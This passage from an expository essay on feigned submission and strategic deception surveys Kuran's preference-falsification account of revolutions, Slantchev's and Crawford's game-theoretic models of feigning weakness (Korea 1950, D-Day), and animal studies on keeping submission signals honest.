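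Nobody in the second group can see this. All ten may want a revolt, but each sees at most one person acting, and the nine who stay quiet mislead one another as well as the government. Kuran gives a similar example with a larger population. The government has everyone's public support and keeps it as long as people expect the opposition to attract less than 20%. Once they expect more, people change sides until nobody supports the government, even though it looked unanimously popular shortly before.

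The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 shows how badly even well-informed people can misjudge hidden support. Kuran reports that in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's permission to stay in France was running out, and his aides were trying to find him another place of exile. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran later applied the same explanation to the revolutions of 1989, arguing that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

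A pretender who is waiting for the right moment may have a plan that depends on allies who are hiding from her as carefully as she is hiding from her opponent. Her act also makes it harder for them to reveal themselves, because each person who appears loyal increases the reward for looking loyal. She could wait for years because she thinks she is alone, while they wait for the same reason.

Someone usually has to stop pretending before the others can learn much. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) attributes this explanation of the 1989 uprisings to Kuran and Susanne Lohmann. In their account, the most determined protesters act first and reveal how widespread the discontent is, and each person who joins them reveals more. Barbera (2019) argues that mass protests give better information about people's willingness to take part than easier forms of communication, such as social media.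 A small group can also try to create a false impression of support. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to raise the public's estimate of how strong opposition to the government is.

### Reading dissent into silence

Hidden dissent is easy to find after a government has fallen. Frightened people and contented people can both be silent, so silence alone is no evidence of either fear or contentment. A historian can explain a revolt by saying that people had been hiding their anger, and the absence of one by saying that they are still hiding it, which makes the explanation hard to refute.

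Kuran recognises part of this problem, arguing that a revolution exposes so many conflicts that almost any writer can use them to make it look inevitable. His definition also makes private preferences testable in principle, because a secret ballot held before the revolution could show what people wanted. Their memories afterwards are much less reliable. According to a summary of *Now out of never*, people who join a growing movement present themselves as long-standing members.

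*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test Kuran's explanation of why such sudden collapses are possible but rare. Simulations can show that the mechanism is coherent, but they cannot show that the people of a particular country were hiding their views.

In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, Kurzman (2004) argues that Iranians in 1978 and 1979 were so confused about what was happening that they could not predict their own behaviour. If so, many of them may have decided to revolt as they watched the crowds grow, rather than already having a settled wish to revolt and waiting for others to join them.

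Kurzman's evidence does support one part of the threshold model, the claim that people respond to what they expect others to do. In surveys of a Dutch union movement, West German opponents of nuclear power and East Germans in 1989, people who expected larger protests were more likely to join in. A worker at a cement factory near Isfahan recalled that he spoke up once he was certain the people were not for the Shah. His remark fits either an opinion he had long hidden or one he formed that month.

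Scott's account faces a similar objection, because people also perform for their friends. An employee who tells her colleagues that she will ruin the manager may be saying what they want to hear, just as she does when she apologises to him. A researcher who overhears her has found resentment but not necessarily a plan. In Scott's defence, people who really are plotting try to leave no evidence. Kurzman notes that the council Khomeini appointed in Tehran produced no minutes or other documents until the revolution had won. A lack of records before a revolt is therefore weak evidence that nobody was preparing one.

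Scott and Kuran also differ over whether hidden opinions last. In Kuran's 1989 model, outside events such as an economic downturn can change what people privately want, but hiding their views does not. However, according to a summary of his ideas by Living Economics, when nobody dares to express a view, people hear fewer arguments for it, and some eventually stop thinking of it. The subordinates Scott describes avoid this by talking among themselves. A pretender who has no one to talk to is more at risk, as is a movement that needs to recruit people too young to remember the original grievance.

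### Acts that cannot be undone

Obedience often requires action as well as silence. Suppose the manager asks the employee to sign a warning against a colleague who has complained about him. The demand can damage her plan whether or not he intends it as a test of her loyalty. If she signs, the colleague may lose his job, and she may lose her best witness. Others who were thinking of complaining will want more people to join them before they try. In the group of ten, a single act like this could raise the second person's threshold from 1 to 2 and prevent a revolt that all ten would have joined.

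Doing useful work for the opponent can cause similar harm more slowly. To be convincing, the employee has to do her job well, and if the department prospers, the manager will find it easier to dismiss her complaint as a personal grudge. The work also takes time and energy she could have spent gathering evidence.

Howard Campbell, the narrator of Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Mother Night*, is an extreme case. He is an American agent who broadcasts Nazi propaganda so that he can pass coded messages to the Allies. Near the end of the war, his German father-in-law tells him that he no longer cares whether Campbell was a spy, because Campbell could never have served the enemy as well as he had served Germany. Campbell still carried out his plan, but the harm from his broadcasts may have outweighed the good from his messages.

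Winning may not repair the damage. The colleague who lost his job has no reason to care that the employee signed the warning reluctantly. When she says she was on his side all along, she will sound like everyone who changed sides once the manager was beaten. A dated letter left with a lawyer would support her story, and rereading it could remind her what she meant to do. But if the manager got hold of it while she was still pretending, it would prove her apology was false.

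## How a pretence can work on an opponent who expects it

An employee who has kept to his plan through months of obedience still has to deceive a manager who knows that some apologies are false. A rational manager knows roughly how many people pretend and what they would say, so he can discount an apology before he hears it. It is therefore puzzling that pretending ever works on him.

Two models explain how a pretence can work on an opponent who expects it. In Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness*, both sides are fully rational, but precautions use up resources, so the opponent takes them only when she is suspicious enough. In Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), some people believe whatever they hear and others assume the opposite, and their presence lets a clever liar beat even a clever opponent.

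### A strong challenger who makes a weak one's demand

In Slantchev's model, a challenger and his opponent dispute a prize worth 1. The challenger makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of it. If she accepts, she keeps the rest. If she refuses, they go to war and the winner takes the whole prize. Before the fighting starts, she can arm, which costs her something but lowers his chance of winning. The challenger is either strong or weak, and only he knows which.

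A strong challenger who makes a modest demand is feigning weakness rather than submission, but his opponent has the same problem as the manager. She has to decide how heavily to guard against someone who may be more dangerous than he looks.

Suppose the challenger's chances of winning a war are as follows.

| | Strong challenger | Weak challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent has not armed | 90% | 20% |
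| Opponent has armed | 60% | 15% |

War lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, and arming lowers the opponent's by another 0.1. Before she hears a demand, the opponent thinks the challenger is equally likely to be strong or weak.

Arming cuts a strong challenger's chance of winning by 0.3 but a weak one's by only 0.05, so it is worth its cost only against a strong one. If $q$ is her probability that he is strong, she should arm when

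$$0.3q+0.05(1-q)>0.1,$$

which means when $q$ is above 0.2.

In one equilibrium, a weak challenger always demands 0.39. A strong one demands 0.75 three times in four and otherwise copies the weak one by demanding 0.39. The opponent refuses the smaller demand 40% of the time and the larger one 88% of the time. If she refuses, she arms before fighting only when the demand was the larger one.

We can check that nobody can do better by considering 1,000 such crises. All 500 weak challengers demand 0.39, and so do 125 of the 500 strong ones. Strong challengers make 125 of these 625 demands, or exactly 20%, which is the point where arming stops being worth the money for the opponent.

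If she accepts a demand for 0.39, she keeps 0.61. If she refuses and fights unarmed, she has an 80% chance of beating a weak challenger and a 10% chance of beating a strong one, so she can expect $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.1-0.05=0.61$. These are equal, so she has no reason to change how often she refuses. Only a strong challenger demands 0.75. Accepting that demand leaves her 0.25, and arming and fighting is also worth $0.4-0.05-0.1=0.25$, so again she has no reason to change.

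A war is worth 0.85 to a strong challenger if she is unarmed and 0.55 if she has armed. His two demands are worth

$$0.4\times0.85+0.6\times0.39=0.574$$

and

$$0.88\times0.55+0.12\times0.75=0.574.$$

A weak challenger gets 0.294 by demanding 0.39, but would get only 0.178 if he bluffed by demanding 0.75. He would get 0.25 by demanding 0.25, which his opponent would accept even if she were sure he was weak. Demands between these figures don't help anyone, because Slantchev assumes that she treats a larger demand as stronger evidence of strength and refuses it at least as often.

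Over the 1,000 crises, the opponent fights 250 wars unarmed, 50 of them against strong challengers. She knows this will happen, but to be ready for those 50 she would have to arm for all 250, at a total cost of 25. Arming would save her 15 against the strong challengers and 10 against the weak ones, also 25 in total, so she would gain nothing by it. The pretence therefore catches her unarmed in 50 wars even though her estimate of the odds is exactly right.

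The pretence works only because most strong challengers don't attempt it. If all 500 made the modest demand, half of the modest demands would come from them, and she would arm every time she refused one. The manager who relaxes when the chance of a feigner is below 20% will still relax if 17 feigners apologise alongside 70 sincere submitters. If all 30 potential feigners apologise, he keeps watching everyone. An employee's false apology is therefore more likely to work if other people with the same grievance prefer to fight openly.

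Weak challengers gain from the strong ones who imitate them. If the opponent were sure that a challenger was weak, she would concede only 0.25, but she concedes up to 0.39 because he might be strong. Slantchev concludes that this puts democracies at a disadvantage when they are unwilling to fight, because open debate makes their unwillingness hard to hide. A visibly unwilling leader will get worse terms than one who keeps the other side guessing. Sincere employees don't benefit from feigners in this way, because a suspicious manager watches them more closely instead of offering them more.

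### Hoping for a refusal

The strong challenger in this example makes his modest demand as bait, hoping that his opponent will refuse it and go to war unprepared. If she accepts, he gets only 0.39, less than the 0.55 he would get by fighting her even if she had armed. She has to refuse at least 35% of the time for the bait to be worth offering. If she refused more than 58% of the time, weak challengers would switch to the safe demand of 0.25, and a strong one could no longer pass as weak by making the modest demand. The 40% in the example is one of many refusal rates that would work.

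This part of the argument is fragile. Slantchev also analyses a version in which both sides choose how hard to fight. A strong challenger still does worse in war when his opponent is more convinced of his strength, because she fights harder. But he can't use a modest demand as bait, since weak challengers would not run the necessary risk of war. Slantchev suspects that this is an accident of the formula he used for the chance of winning. In the equilibria he singles out in this version, the opponent always accepts the modest demand, so a strong challenger who feigns weakness settles for less and never gets to use his surprise.

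In a version that Slantchev presented in 2008, each side is unsure of the other's strength, and surprise has a smaller but more believable role. In his numerical example, a strong challenger feigns weakness 30% of the time by demanding 0.45 instead of 0.91. The opponent refuses the smaller demand 27% of the time and the larger one 70% of the time. War is worth 0.31 to the challenger if he has feigned weakness and 0.20 if he has revealed his strength. He would rather the opponent accepted the 0.45, but if she refuses, he fights on better terms than if he had revealed his strength.

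### Why a larger gain from surprise makes feigning rarer

It seems obvious that people should feign more often when surprise would gain them more. In Slantchev's model they feign less often. Let $k$ be the cost of arming, and let $d_S$ and $d_W$ be the amounts by which arming reduces a strong and a weak challenger's chances of winning. The opponent arms when her probability that he is strong exceeds

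$$q^*=\frac{k-d_W}{d_S-d_W}.$$

If $p$ is her probability before she hears a demand, the share of strong challengers who feign weakness is

$$f=\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}.$$

Suppose a strong challenger's chance of beating an unarmed opponent rises from 90% to 95%. Surprise is now worth more to him, but it would also hurt her more, so she arms when the probability that he is strong reaches 17% instead of 20%. Only 100 strong challengers can now hide among the 500 weak ones before she starts arming, so the share of strong challengers who feign falls from 25% to 20%. The modest demand also shrinks, from 0.39 to 0.375.

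| Change to the example | Probability of strength at which she arms | Share of strong challengers who feign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% |
| Strong challenger beats an unarmed opponent 95% of the time | 17% | 20% |
| Strong challenger beats an armed opponent 70% of the time | 33% | 50% |
| Arming costs 0.15 | 40% | 67% |
| 70% of challengers are strong | 20% | 11% |

A challenger who does well even against an armed opponent feigns more often, because arming is less useful to the opponent, who therefore arms less readily. Strong challengers feign less often when they are more common, because they have fewer weak ones to hide among. Slantchev's formula gives this last result, although his wording suggests the reverse.

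An agent who could do great harm will find it difficult to make a pretence work. If a false apology could cost the manager his job, he has reason to keep watching the employee even when he thinks she is probably sincere, but he may not bother if she could only embarrass him at a meeting. An agent who wants her opponent to relax should therefore seem unable to do much harm, as well as sorry.

Feigning weakness helps a strong challenger only if arming costs his opponent between 0.05 and 0.3. If it cost less, she would arm against everyone, and nobody could surprise her. If it cost more, she would never arm, and he would gain nothing by hiding his strength. The opponent can therefore stop the pretence by finding cheaper precautions.

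All of this assumes that the opponent knows how common strong challengers are. If she thought only 10% were strong when the true share was half, every strong challenger could copy a weak one without provoking her to arm. The model also doesn't let her investigate by sending scouts, making a counteroffer or asking for a concession that a strong challenger would refuse. And a strong challenger has no particular reason to feign exactly a quarter of the time, since both demands are worth the same to him. The pattern is easier to believe as a description of many challengers, only some of whom feign, than of one who chooses at random.

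### China's entry into the Korean War

Slantchev developed the model to explain why China hid its strength in 1950. By late September, United Nations forces under American command had broken the North Korean army. The American government had to decide whether to send those forces across the 38th parallel into North Korea and unify the country. China objected, and American officials looked for signs that it was ready to fight.

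The officials found few signs that China would intervene. China had not sent large forces south of the Yalu River, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had also failed to act at the best military moment, just after the American landing at Inchon. It had issued propaganda and sent warnings, but the warnings were somewhat contradictory and came through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. The officials concluded that the risk of Chinese intervention was negligible.

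In late November the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November that he hoped would get his soldiers home by Christmas. But China had already moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea along winding mountain roads. The troops hid during the day. Any unit that had to march in daylight stood still when aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot a man who moved. The Chinese then counterattacked and shattered the offensive.

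The strategist Thomas Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain. If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, it could have entered North Korea early and openly. The UN command might then have been content with what it had already won. By hiding its army, China gained a surprise attack but gave up the chance to prevent the war.

Slantchev argues that an open mobilisation might have failed to deter the Americans and would then have made the war much harder to win. American aircraft could have destroyed the Chinese troops before they fought, and the United States could have sent more forces. China also softened its demand at one point, saying that South Korean troops could cross the parallel as long as the Americans did not. Like the modest demand in the model, this offered China a tolerable settlement if the Americans accepted and made China look weak if they did not.

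Slantchev rejects two rival readings. Richard Ned Lebow argued in 1981 that China's threat was credible and that American leaders mistakenly dismissed it. If so, China had done enough to show its resolve, and the American mistake is what needs explaining. According to Slantchev, Chen Jian argued in 1994 that Chinese leaders were eager for a fight. If they were, they had no reason to deter a war, and their secrecy would have been an ordinary attempt at military surprise.

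Slantchev's reading requires that China wanted to prevent unification without a war but was preparing for one in case that failed. He cites Mao's long hesitation before choosing a strategy, which is hard to explain if Mao was simply eager to fight. But he also concedes that by the time Mao decided to intervene, China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support, and that war may have been unavoidable by November. If so, China had nothing left to gain from bargaining, and military surprise is enough to explain why it hid its troops that month. The model would then apply only to the earlier weeks.

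The American side fits the model less well. The opponent in the worked example knows that one modest demand in five comes from a strong challenger, and she fights unarmed because that risk is too small to justify arming. American officials, by contrast, thought the danger was negligible. They may have taken a sensible risk and lost, or they may have misread the evidence. One disaster is not enough to tell which, because even an opponent who judges the odds correctly will sometimes lose.

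Their inference from China's inactivity was natural, because people who expect a threat to be noisy relax when they hear nothing. In *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, Noor and Payró (2026) model a predator that approaches its prey over many periods, and find that even a rational and suspicious prey can relax when it hears nothing.

A successful pretence can also mislead the pretender. Slantchev notes that a state which has encouraged its enemy's overconfidence will tend to ignore the enemy's shows of strength, because it assumes they come from the false belief it planted. Suppose the employee sees that her manager has relaxed and thinks her apology is the reason. He may instead have relaxed because a lawyer told him that her complaint would fail.

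Other researchers disagree about how often strong states should hide their strength. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that weak states can also benefit from concealment, because an enemy that does not know what it is facing may choose the wrong military strategy. *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* argues for the opposite tactic, in which a strong state accepts a disadvantage that a weaker one would not risk. In its example, from the American Civil War, Lincoln and his secretary of state, William Seward, accepted the risks of forgoing emancipation to show that they believed the Union could win despite its defeats. A strong state has more reason to reveal its strength when the enemy can do little with the information.

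### Why talk fails in pure conflict

Slantchev's challenger sends his message by making a demand, and the demand affects what he gets. Crawford asks how an enemy could be misled by words that have no direct effect on what the sender gets. His example is the Allied choice between invading France at Calais or Normandy in 1944. An undefended Calais would have been worth more to the Allies because it was easier to invade. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. If an undefended Normandy is worth 1 and an undefended Calais 1.4, the Allies' gains are as follows:

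| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

If either side were predictable, the other would take advantage of it, so both have to choose at random. In equilibrium the Allies attack Calais 42% of the time and the Germans defend it 58% of the time. The Allies' average gain is 0.58.

Now suppose the Allies announce a target before they attack. If their announcements were usually true, the Germans would defend the named target, and the Allies would do better to lie. If the announcements were usually false, the Germans would defend the other place, and the Allies would do better to tell the truth. Any information in the announcement helps the Germans and therefore hurts the Allies. In equilibrium, the announcement is unrelated to where the Allies attack, and the Germans ignore it.

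This is a stronger result than the one about Sally and the demanding job. Sally and the firm share some interests, so she can sometimes tell it something useful. Enemies with exactly opposite interests cannot both gain by communicating. Yet Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception plan, consisted largely of messages that took little effort to send, and the Germans over-defended Calais.

### Literal-minded players

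Crawford explains this by supposing that some senders and receivers, whom he calls "Mortals", follow simple rules instead of reasoning all the way to equilibrium. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A slightly more cunning sender expects to be believed and therefore lies. A receiver who expects that lie assumes the opposite of what he hears. A sender who expects this tells the truth, and so on.

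These senders end up as either truth-tellers or liars, however many steps they take, and the receivers end up as either believers or inverters, who assume the opposite of every message. All the rule-following senders attack Calais, in most cases because they think their message has drawn the Germans away from it. The remaining players, called "Sophisticated", know how common each kind of player is and choose the best response, but they can't tell which kind they are facing.

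Suppose that of 100 possible Allied commanders, 20 are truth-tellers, 60 are liars and 20 are sophisticated. Of 100 possible German commanders, 45 are believers, 15 are inverters and 40 are sophisticated.

A sophisticated German who hears "Normandy" knows he is facing a liar, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", the sender may be one of the 20 truth-tellers, who will attack there, or one of the 20 sophisticated commanders, who will attack Normandy. He would lose 1 to each sophisticated commander if he defended Calais, or 20 in total, and 1.4 to each truth-teller if he defended Normandy, or 28 in total. So he defends Calais whichever message he hears.

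A sophisticated Allied commander can work this out, and has four options.

| Announces | Attacks | Germans who defend the wrong place | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.85 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | 0.63 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.55 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | 0.21 |

The best choice is to announce Calais and attack Normandy, as the Allies did. Crawford was puzzled that the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the richer target. That would have worked against Germans who believed the feint, but sophisticated Germans would have been waiting at Calais.

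Two conditions have to hold. Sophisticated senders must be fewer than 1.4 times as common as truth-tellers, or a sophisticated German who heard "Calais" would no longer be sure to defend it. Believers must outnumber inverters, but there must not be so many of them that attacking Calais becomes more profitable. If $r_B$ and $r_I$ are the shares of believers and inverters among the Germans, this second limit is

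$$1.4\,r_B+r_I<1.$$

In Crawford's example, liars are three times as common as truth-tellers, and believers are three times as common as inverters. The Allied plan then works as described if fewer than 58% of receivers are believers and fewer than 26% of senders are sophisticated. If more than 58% of receivers are believers, the Allies should announce an attack on Normandy but attack Calais.

A sophisticated German loses to every sophisticated Allied commander, even though he knows that half of the commanders who announce Calais will attack Normandy. By Sobel's measure, the ones who attack Normandy have not deceived him, since the only other message, "Normandy", would have made him certain of an attack on Calais and left his beliefs further from the truth. He accepts these losses to avoid larger ones to the truth-tellers. His average loss is 0.2, compared with 0.28 for an inverter and 1.04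 for a believer. It would be 0.58 if everyone were sophisticated, so he does better when some enemies are simple-minded, even though their presence allows the sophisticated ones to beat him.

### Whether real opponents are like this

Nobody counted the believers among German commanders, so it is hard to say whether Crawford's conditions held in 1944. Crawford calls the limits plausible. But governments presumably try to choose cunning people to plan deceptions, and sophisticated planners may have made up more than 26% of the total. When sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, the model gives the ordinary result, in which the message doesn't change what either side can expect. Crawford admits in *Deceived while Rational?*, a 2019 lecture, that the real history of D-Day was much more complex than his example.

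Hendricks and McAfee explain the same operation without assuming any literal-minded players. In their model, the attacker divides his forces between two places and the defender sees a noisy signal of the division, so a feint ties up real forces. In equilibrium the attacker sometimes tries to misdirect the defender, and the attempt sometimes succeeds. Crawford objects that plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks are closer to cheap talk, because they cost very little compared with an army. The model also treats the two places as interchangeable, so it cannot explain why the Allies chose Calais for the feint. But it is more realistic than Crawford's if the defender watches troop movements as well as listening to announcements.

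Experimental evidence suggests that people take messages too literally. Crawford describes a study by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who tried to guess the number. In one version, the sender wanted the guess to be two higher than the truth. Senders exaggerated, but their messages were still higher when the true number was higher, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. Fully rational receivers would have ignored the messages and always guessed 3. This is only indirect evidence about enemies, because the players' interests were not completely opposed.

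A betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues, which Crawford also describes, comes closer to pure conflict. The state is A, B or C. A player who passes gets 10, and if both players bet, they get the following amounts.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and Player 2 learns only whether it is A. If Player 1 hears that it is not C, he should pass. Betting looks attractive because he would get 25 in state A and 5 in state B, an average of 15, but Player 2 would never bet in state A, so a bet can go ahead only in state B. Once Player 2 realises this, he should expect any bet to take place in state C, where he gets 5, so he should pass as well. Rational players would never bet with each other, but about half of the participants were willing to.

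The mistake is to look at the average outcome without asking who would agree to the bet. A manager makes a similar mistake if he accepts an apology because most employees are sincere, without considering which of them would offer that apology at that moment. But these experiments mostly show how people behave in an unfamiliar game. Crawford accepts that people can learn to play an equilibrium if they repeat the same situation often enough. So a manager who has heard a hundred apologies, and later learned which were false, should be harder to fool than a general facing his first invasion.

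Experience need not eliminate literal-minded players, though. Crawford suggests that sophisticated players would become more common as long as they did better than literal-minded ones. Once there were enough sophisticated players, their advantage would disappear, and both kinds could survive.

An inverter, who assumes that every message is false, can be fooled by a true one. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, sets an ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick to drive him onto the main road, so he chooses the Huarong Road and walks into the ambush.

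A manager who thinks every apology hides a plot is also predictable. An employee who knows this can skip the apology and complain loudly in the corridor, so that he concludes that anyone so open about her anger has nothing planned. If she doesn't know a manager's habits, she has to estimate how common trusting and suspicious managers are. If 45% of managers believe any apology, a false one will work at least 45% of the time, even if all the others keep watching her.

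## What keeps signals of submission honest

A manager can safely believe apologies only while few are false. But his trust makes pretending more attractive, so something has to keep pretenders rare. The simplest evidence comes from animals, because many signal submission by changing colour or posture, and experimenters can fake those signals.

### Why a winner stops fighting

A losing animal can flee, protect itself, or signal that it has given up. The signal helps only if the winner responds by stopping, and winners often do. *Submission signals in animal groups* (Reddon, Ruberto and Reader, 2022) describes fights between veiled chameleons that end when one abruptly darkens and the other quickly becomes less aggressive. A losing male crayfish may adopt the mating posture of a female. Pairs fight less when the loser does this, and the loser is less likely to die.

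Winners also gain by stopping. Fighting on takes time and energy, distracts them from watching for predators and gives the weaker animal a chance to win. *After the fight* (Radford, Morris-Drake and Arbon, 2025) adds that contests can disrupt social relationships, which matters to animals that live in groups.

Suppose two animals are fighting over food worth 10 to each. If they fight to the end, the stronger one has a 90% chance of winning, and each loses 3 by fighting on. The stronger animal can then expect $0.9\times10-3=6$ from fighting on, and the weaker one $0.1\times10-3=-2$. If the weaker one submits and the stronger one accepts, the stronger one gets 10 and the weaker one gets 0, so both do better than they would by fighting on.

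Submission also tends to last. *Higher ultraviolet skin reflectance signals submissiveness in the anemonefish, Amphiprion akindynos* reports on 70 recorded contests. After one fish submitted, the pair typically stopped interacting or interacted only occasionally, and when they did, the loser submitted again. This is a general observation and not a count of broken submissions, because the formal analysis of each contest ended at the first submission.

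Biologists call a submission signal honest if the animal then behaves like the loser of the contest, whatever it intends. An animal that submits today can still honestly challenge the same rival next year.

### Why the loser doesn't attack

The shared gain explains why the stronger animal accepts submission, but not why the weaker one keeps to it. Suppose the loser could submit, wait for the winner to relax and then attack with a 50% chance of winning. If fighting still reduced each animal's payoff by 3, the loser's expected payoff from attacking would be $0.5\times10-3=2$, compared with 0 for sincere submission. The winner's expected payoff would also be only 2.

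The winner should accept submission as long as fewer than half of all submissions are false. But every loser would do better by feigning submission and then launching a surprise attack, so all submissions would be false and winners would stop accepting them. For submission to work, something has to make the surprise attack less attractive.

Reddon and colleagues consider whether the effort of signalling could keep submissive signals honest. Some submissive displays are tiring. A subordinate daffodil cichlid, a small African fish, uses more than three times its routine energy when it quivers its tail in submission. *Why not lie*, an experiment with blue jays, found that birds with conflicting interests deceived each other when signalling took little effort, and did so much less when it took a lot. Birds with a common interest were honest however much effort it took.

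But as with the manager's request for the notes, a demanding signal deters lying only if it is harder on the liar, and a feigning loser gives the same display as a sincere one. If the display reduced the loser's payoff by more than 2, a sincere loser would do better to keep fighting. An exhausting display can still help by leaving the loser too tired to attack well. In the example, a surprise attack isn't worthwhile if its chance of success is below 30%.

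A posture could have the same effect, because an animal that lies still or exposes a vulnerable part of its body would find it hard to attack. If the chance of success fell to 20%, the attack would be worth −1. The posture does little harm to a sincere loser, as long as the winner stops.

Some of these postures may be less vulnerable than they look. A house mouse that rolls onto its back is no less likely to be bitten. The position protects its back and rump and makes it easier to escape or retaliate, so Reddon and colleagues doubt that it is a submission signal. When a Norway rat rolls over, the aggressor does hold back, but the rat may also gain some protection from the position. Wolves lower their ears in submission, which also keeps the ears out of reach. An observer or opponent who assumes that a submissive animal is helpless may therefore be wrong.

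### Why half a submission fails

An animal might try to submit only partly to keep its options open. Reddon and colleagues cite a game-theoretic model by Matsumura and Hayden (2006) as showing that this is unlikely to satisfy an aggressor, and that submission signals can require little effort or risk when both animals benefit from them.

The example shows why a partial submission can fail. If the loser gives up half the food and keeps guarding the rest, the winner gets 5 by accepting but can expect 6 by fighting on, so it should refuse. The loser then gets −2 instead of the 0 it would have got by giving up completely.

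By this calculation, the winner should accept an offer of 70% of the food. But a half-hearted gesture may also be a sign that the loser is still willing to fight. If winners usually ignore such gestures, an animal that badly wants the fight to end has good reason to submit fully. Those that hold back are then mostly the ones willing to continue, so the winner is right to keep fighting.

Animals typically have fewer signals of submission than of aggression, perhaps because an animal can threaten a little and then threaten more, but has less use for a signal that it has almost given up. When animals do vary the strength of a submission signal, they may only be making sure it is noticed. Brown trout that submit in cloudy water turn darker than those in clear water, presumably because a faint change would be hard to see.

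### Honest signals that cost nothing

Punishment can keep submission honest without making sincere losers worse off. Suppose the winner retaliates harder when a surprise attack fails, which causes the attacker an extra loss. If that loss is more than 4, feigning is worth less than 0 and nobody tries it. The winner then never has to retaliate, and sincere losers are believed without giving anything up.

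For a long time, many biologists thought that honesty between rivals had to be expensive. The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi had argued in 1975 that a signal such as the peacock's tail is reliable because it is wasteful. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proved that waste is unnecessary, even when the animals' interests conflict. In their simplest model, an animal of quality $q$ sends a signal $s$ that claims a certain quality, and pays

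$$D(q,s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le q\\ \infty & \text{if } s>q.\end{cases}$$

An animal can claim any quality up to its true quality without losing fitness, but any exaggeration is fatal. Every animal therefore claims exactly its true quality.

Real penalties are rarely so drastic, but Lachmann and colleagues show that a smooth cost can work almost as well. At the animal's true quality, the cost of claiming slightly more has to rise as fast as the benefit. Below that point, the cost can stay close to zero. Biologists had taken a 1990 model by Alan Grafen as support for Zahavi's idea. *The Handicap Principle*, a critique of that idea, similarly points out that Grafen's equations describe how the cost changes when an animal changes its signal, but don't imply that honest animals must bear a high cost.

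Honest signalling can't always be harmless. A begging chick attracts predators whether or not it is hungry, so the danger can't fall only on chicks that exaggerate. Lachmann and colleagues expect signals to stay honest without harming the sender where interests coincide or where the receiver can check the claim. A sparrow can test a rival whose plumage advertises strength by moving closer or starting a fight, whereas a peahen has no way to check a peacock's genes before she mates with him.

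A winner can also tell that a submission was false if the loser then attacks. But the attack may already have hurt the winner, so punishment works best when a surprise attack is unlikely to decide the fight.

When receivers impose the penalty, it depends on the signal they think the sender gave, so an honest animal can also suffer if an opponent misreads it. Lachmann and colleagues conclude that this kind of enforcement favours clear and precise signals.

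### What happens when animals send false signals

If only cheats incur a penalty, watching honest animals will not reveal it. Researchers have to make animals send false signals and see how others respond.

Male veiled chameleons brighten when they are ready to fight and darken when they submit. In *Chameleon Color Change Communicates Conquest and Capitulation*, Ligon (2015) painted 27 males, each of which fought once in bright paint and once in dark paint against unfamiliar, unpainted males of similar size. Five of the six paints should have been indistinguishable from real skin to a chameleon, and the sixth nearly so. Ligon counted a male as dishonest if it approached its opponent when painted dark or failed to approach when painted bright.

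Ligon analysed the 27 contests, out of 54, that had a clear winner. The dishonest males received more aggression, and a pattern that strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But the result depended heavily on one dark male, which approached its opponent and received more aggression than any other animal. When Ligon left that male out, the figure rose to 85%, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule. He kept the male in his main analysis because the study was looking for the penalties of a mismatch between colour and behaviour, and a submissive colour combined with an aggressive approach is the mismatch closest to feigned submission.

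Opponents were also more likely to approach and attack the dishonest males. An extreme score affects a yes-or-no measure less, so this evidence is more robust. However, paint and approach behaviour together explained only about 1% of the variation in whether an opponent attacked, before Ligon allowed for differences between individual animals.

A study of the Princess of Burundi cichlid gives stronger evidence. In *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017) first established what the black stripe on the fish's face signals. They staged 20 territorial fights between fish of the same sex and similar size. By the end, winners had dark stripes and losers had pale ones, so a pale stripe signals submission. The stripe's colour at the start did not predict who would win.

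They then artificially darkened or lightened the stripes, or handled the fish in the same way without changing the stripes. Each fish faced a mirror and reacted to its reflection as if it were a rival.

| Stripe | Aggression, compared with unaltered fish | Speed of first attack, compared with unaltered fish |
|---|---|---|
| Darkened, falsely signalling dominance | 2.6 times as much | 1.7 times as fast |
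| Paled, falsely signalling submission | 1.5 times as much | 1.2 times as fast, but possibly by chance |

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the fish detect and punish false signals of both strength and weakness. The fish attacked the darkened reflections most, whereas a simple preference for weak opponents would have made them attack those least. The mirror makes this conclusion plausible, because a fish with a paled stripe saw a rival that looked beaten but matched every attack.

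The fish may instead have reacted to a strange face. The artificial stripes were darker or paler than any stripe on the unaltered fish. The sham treatment controlled for handling but not for an unusual appearance. A stronger test would use stripes within the natural range and compare rivals that fight back with rivals that don't.

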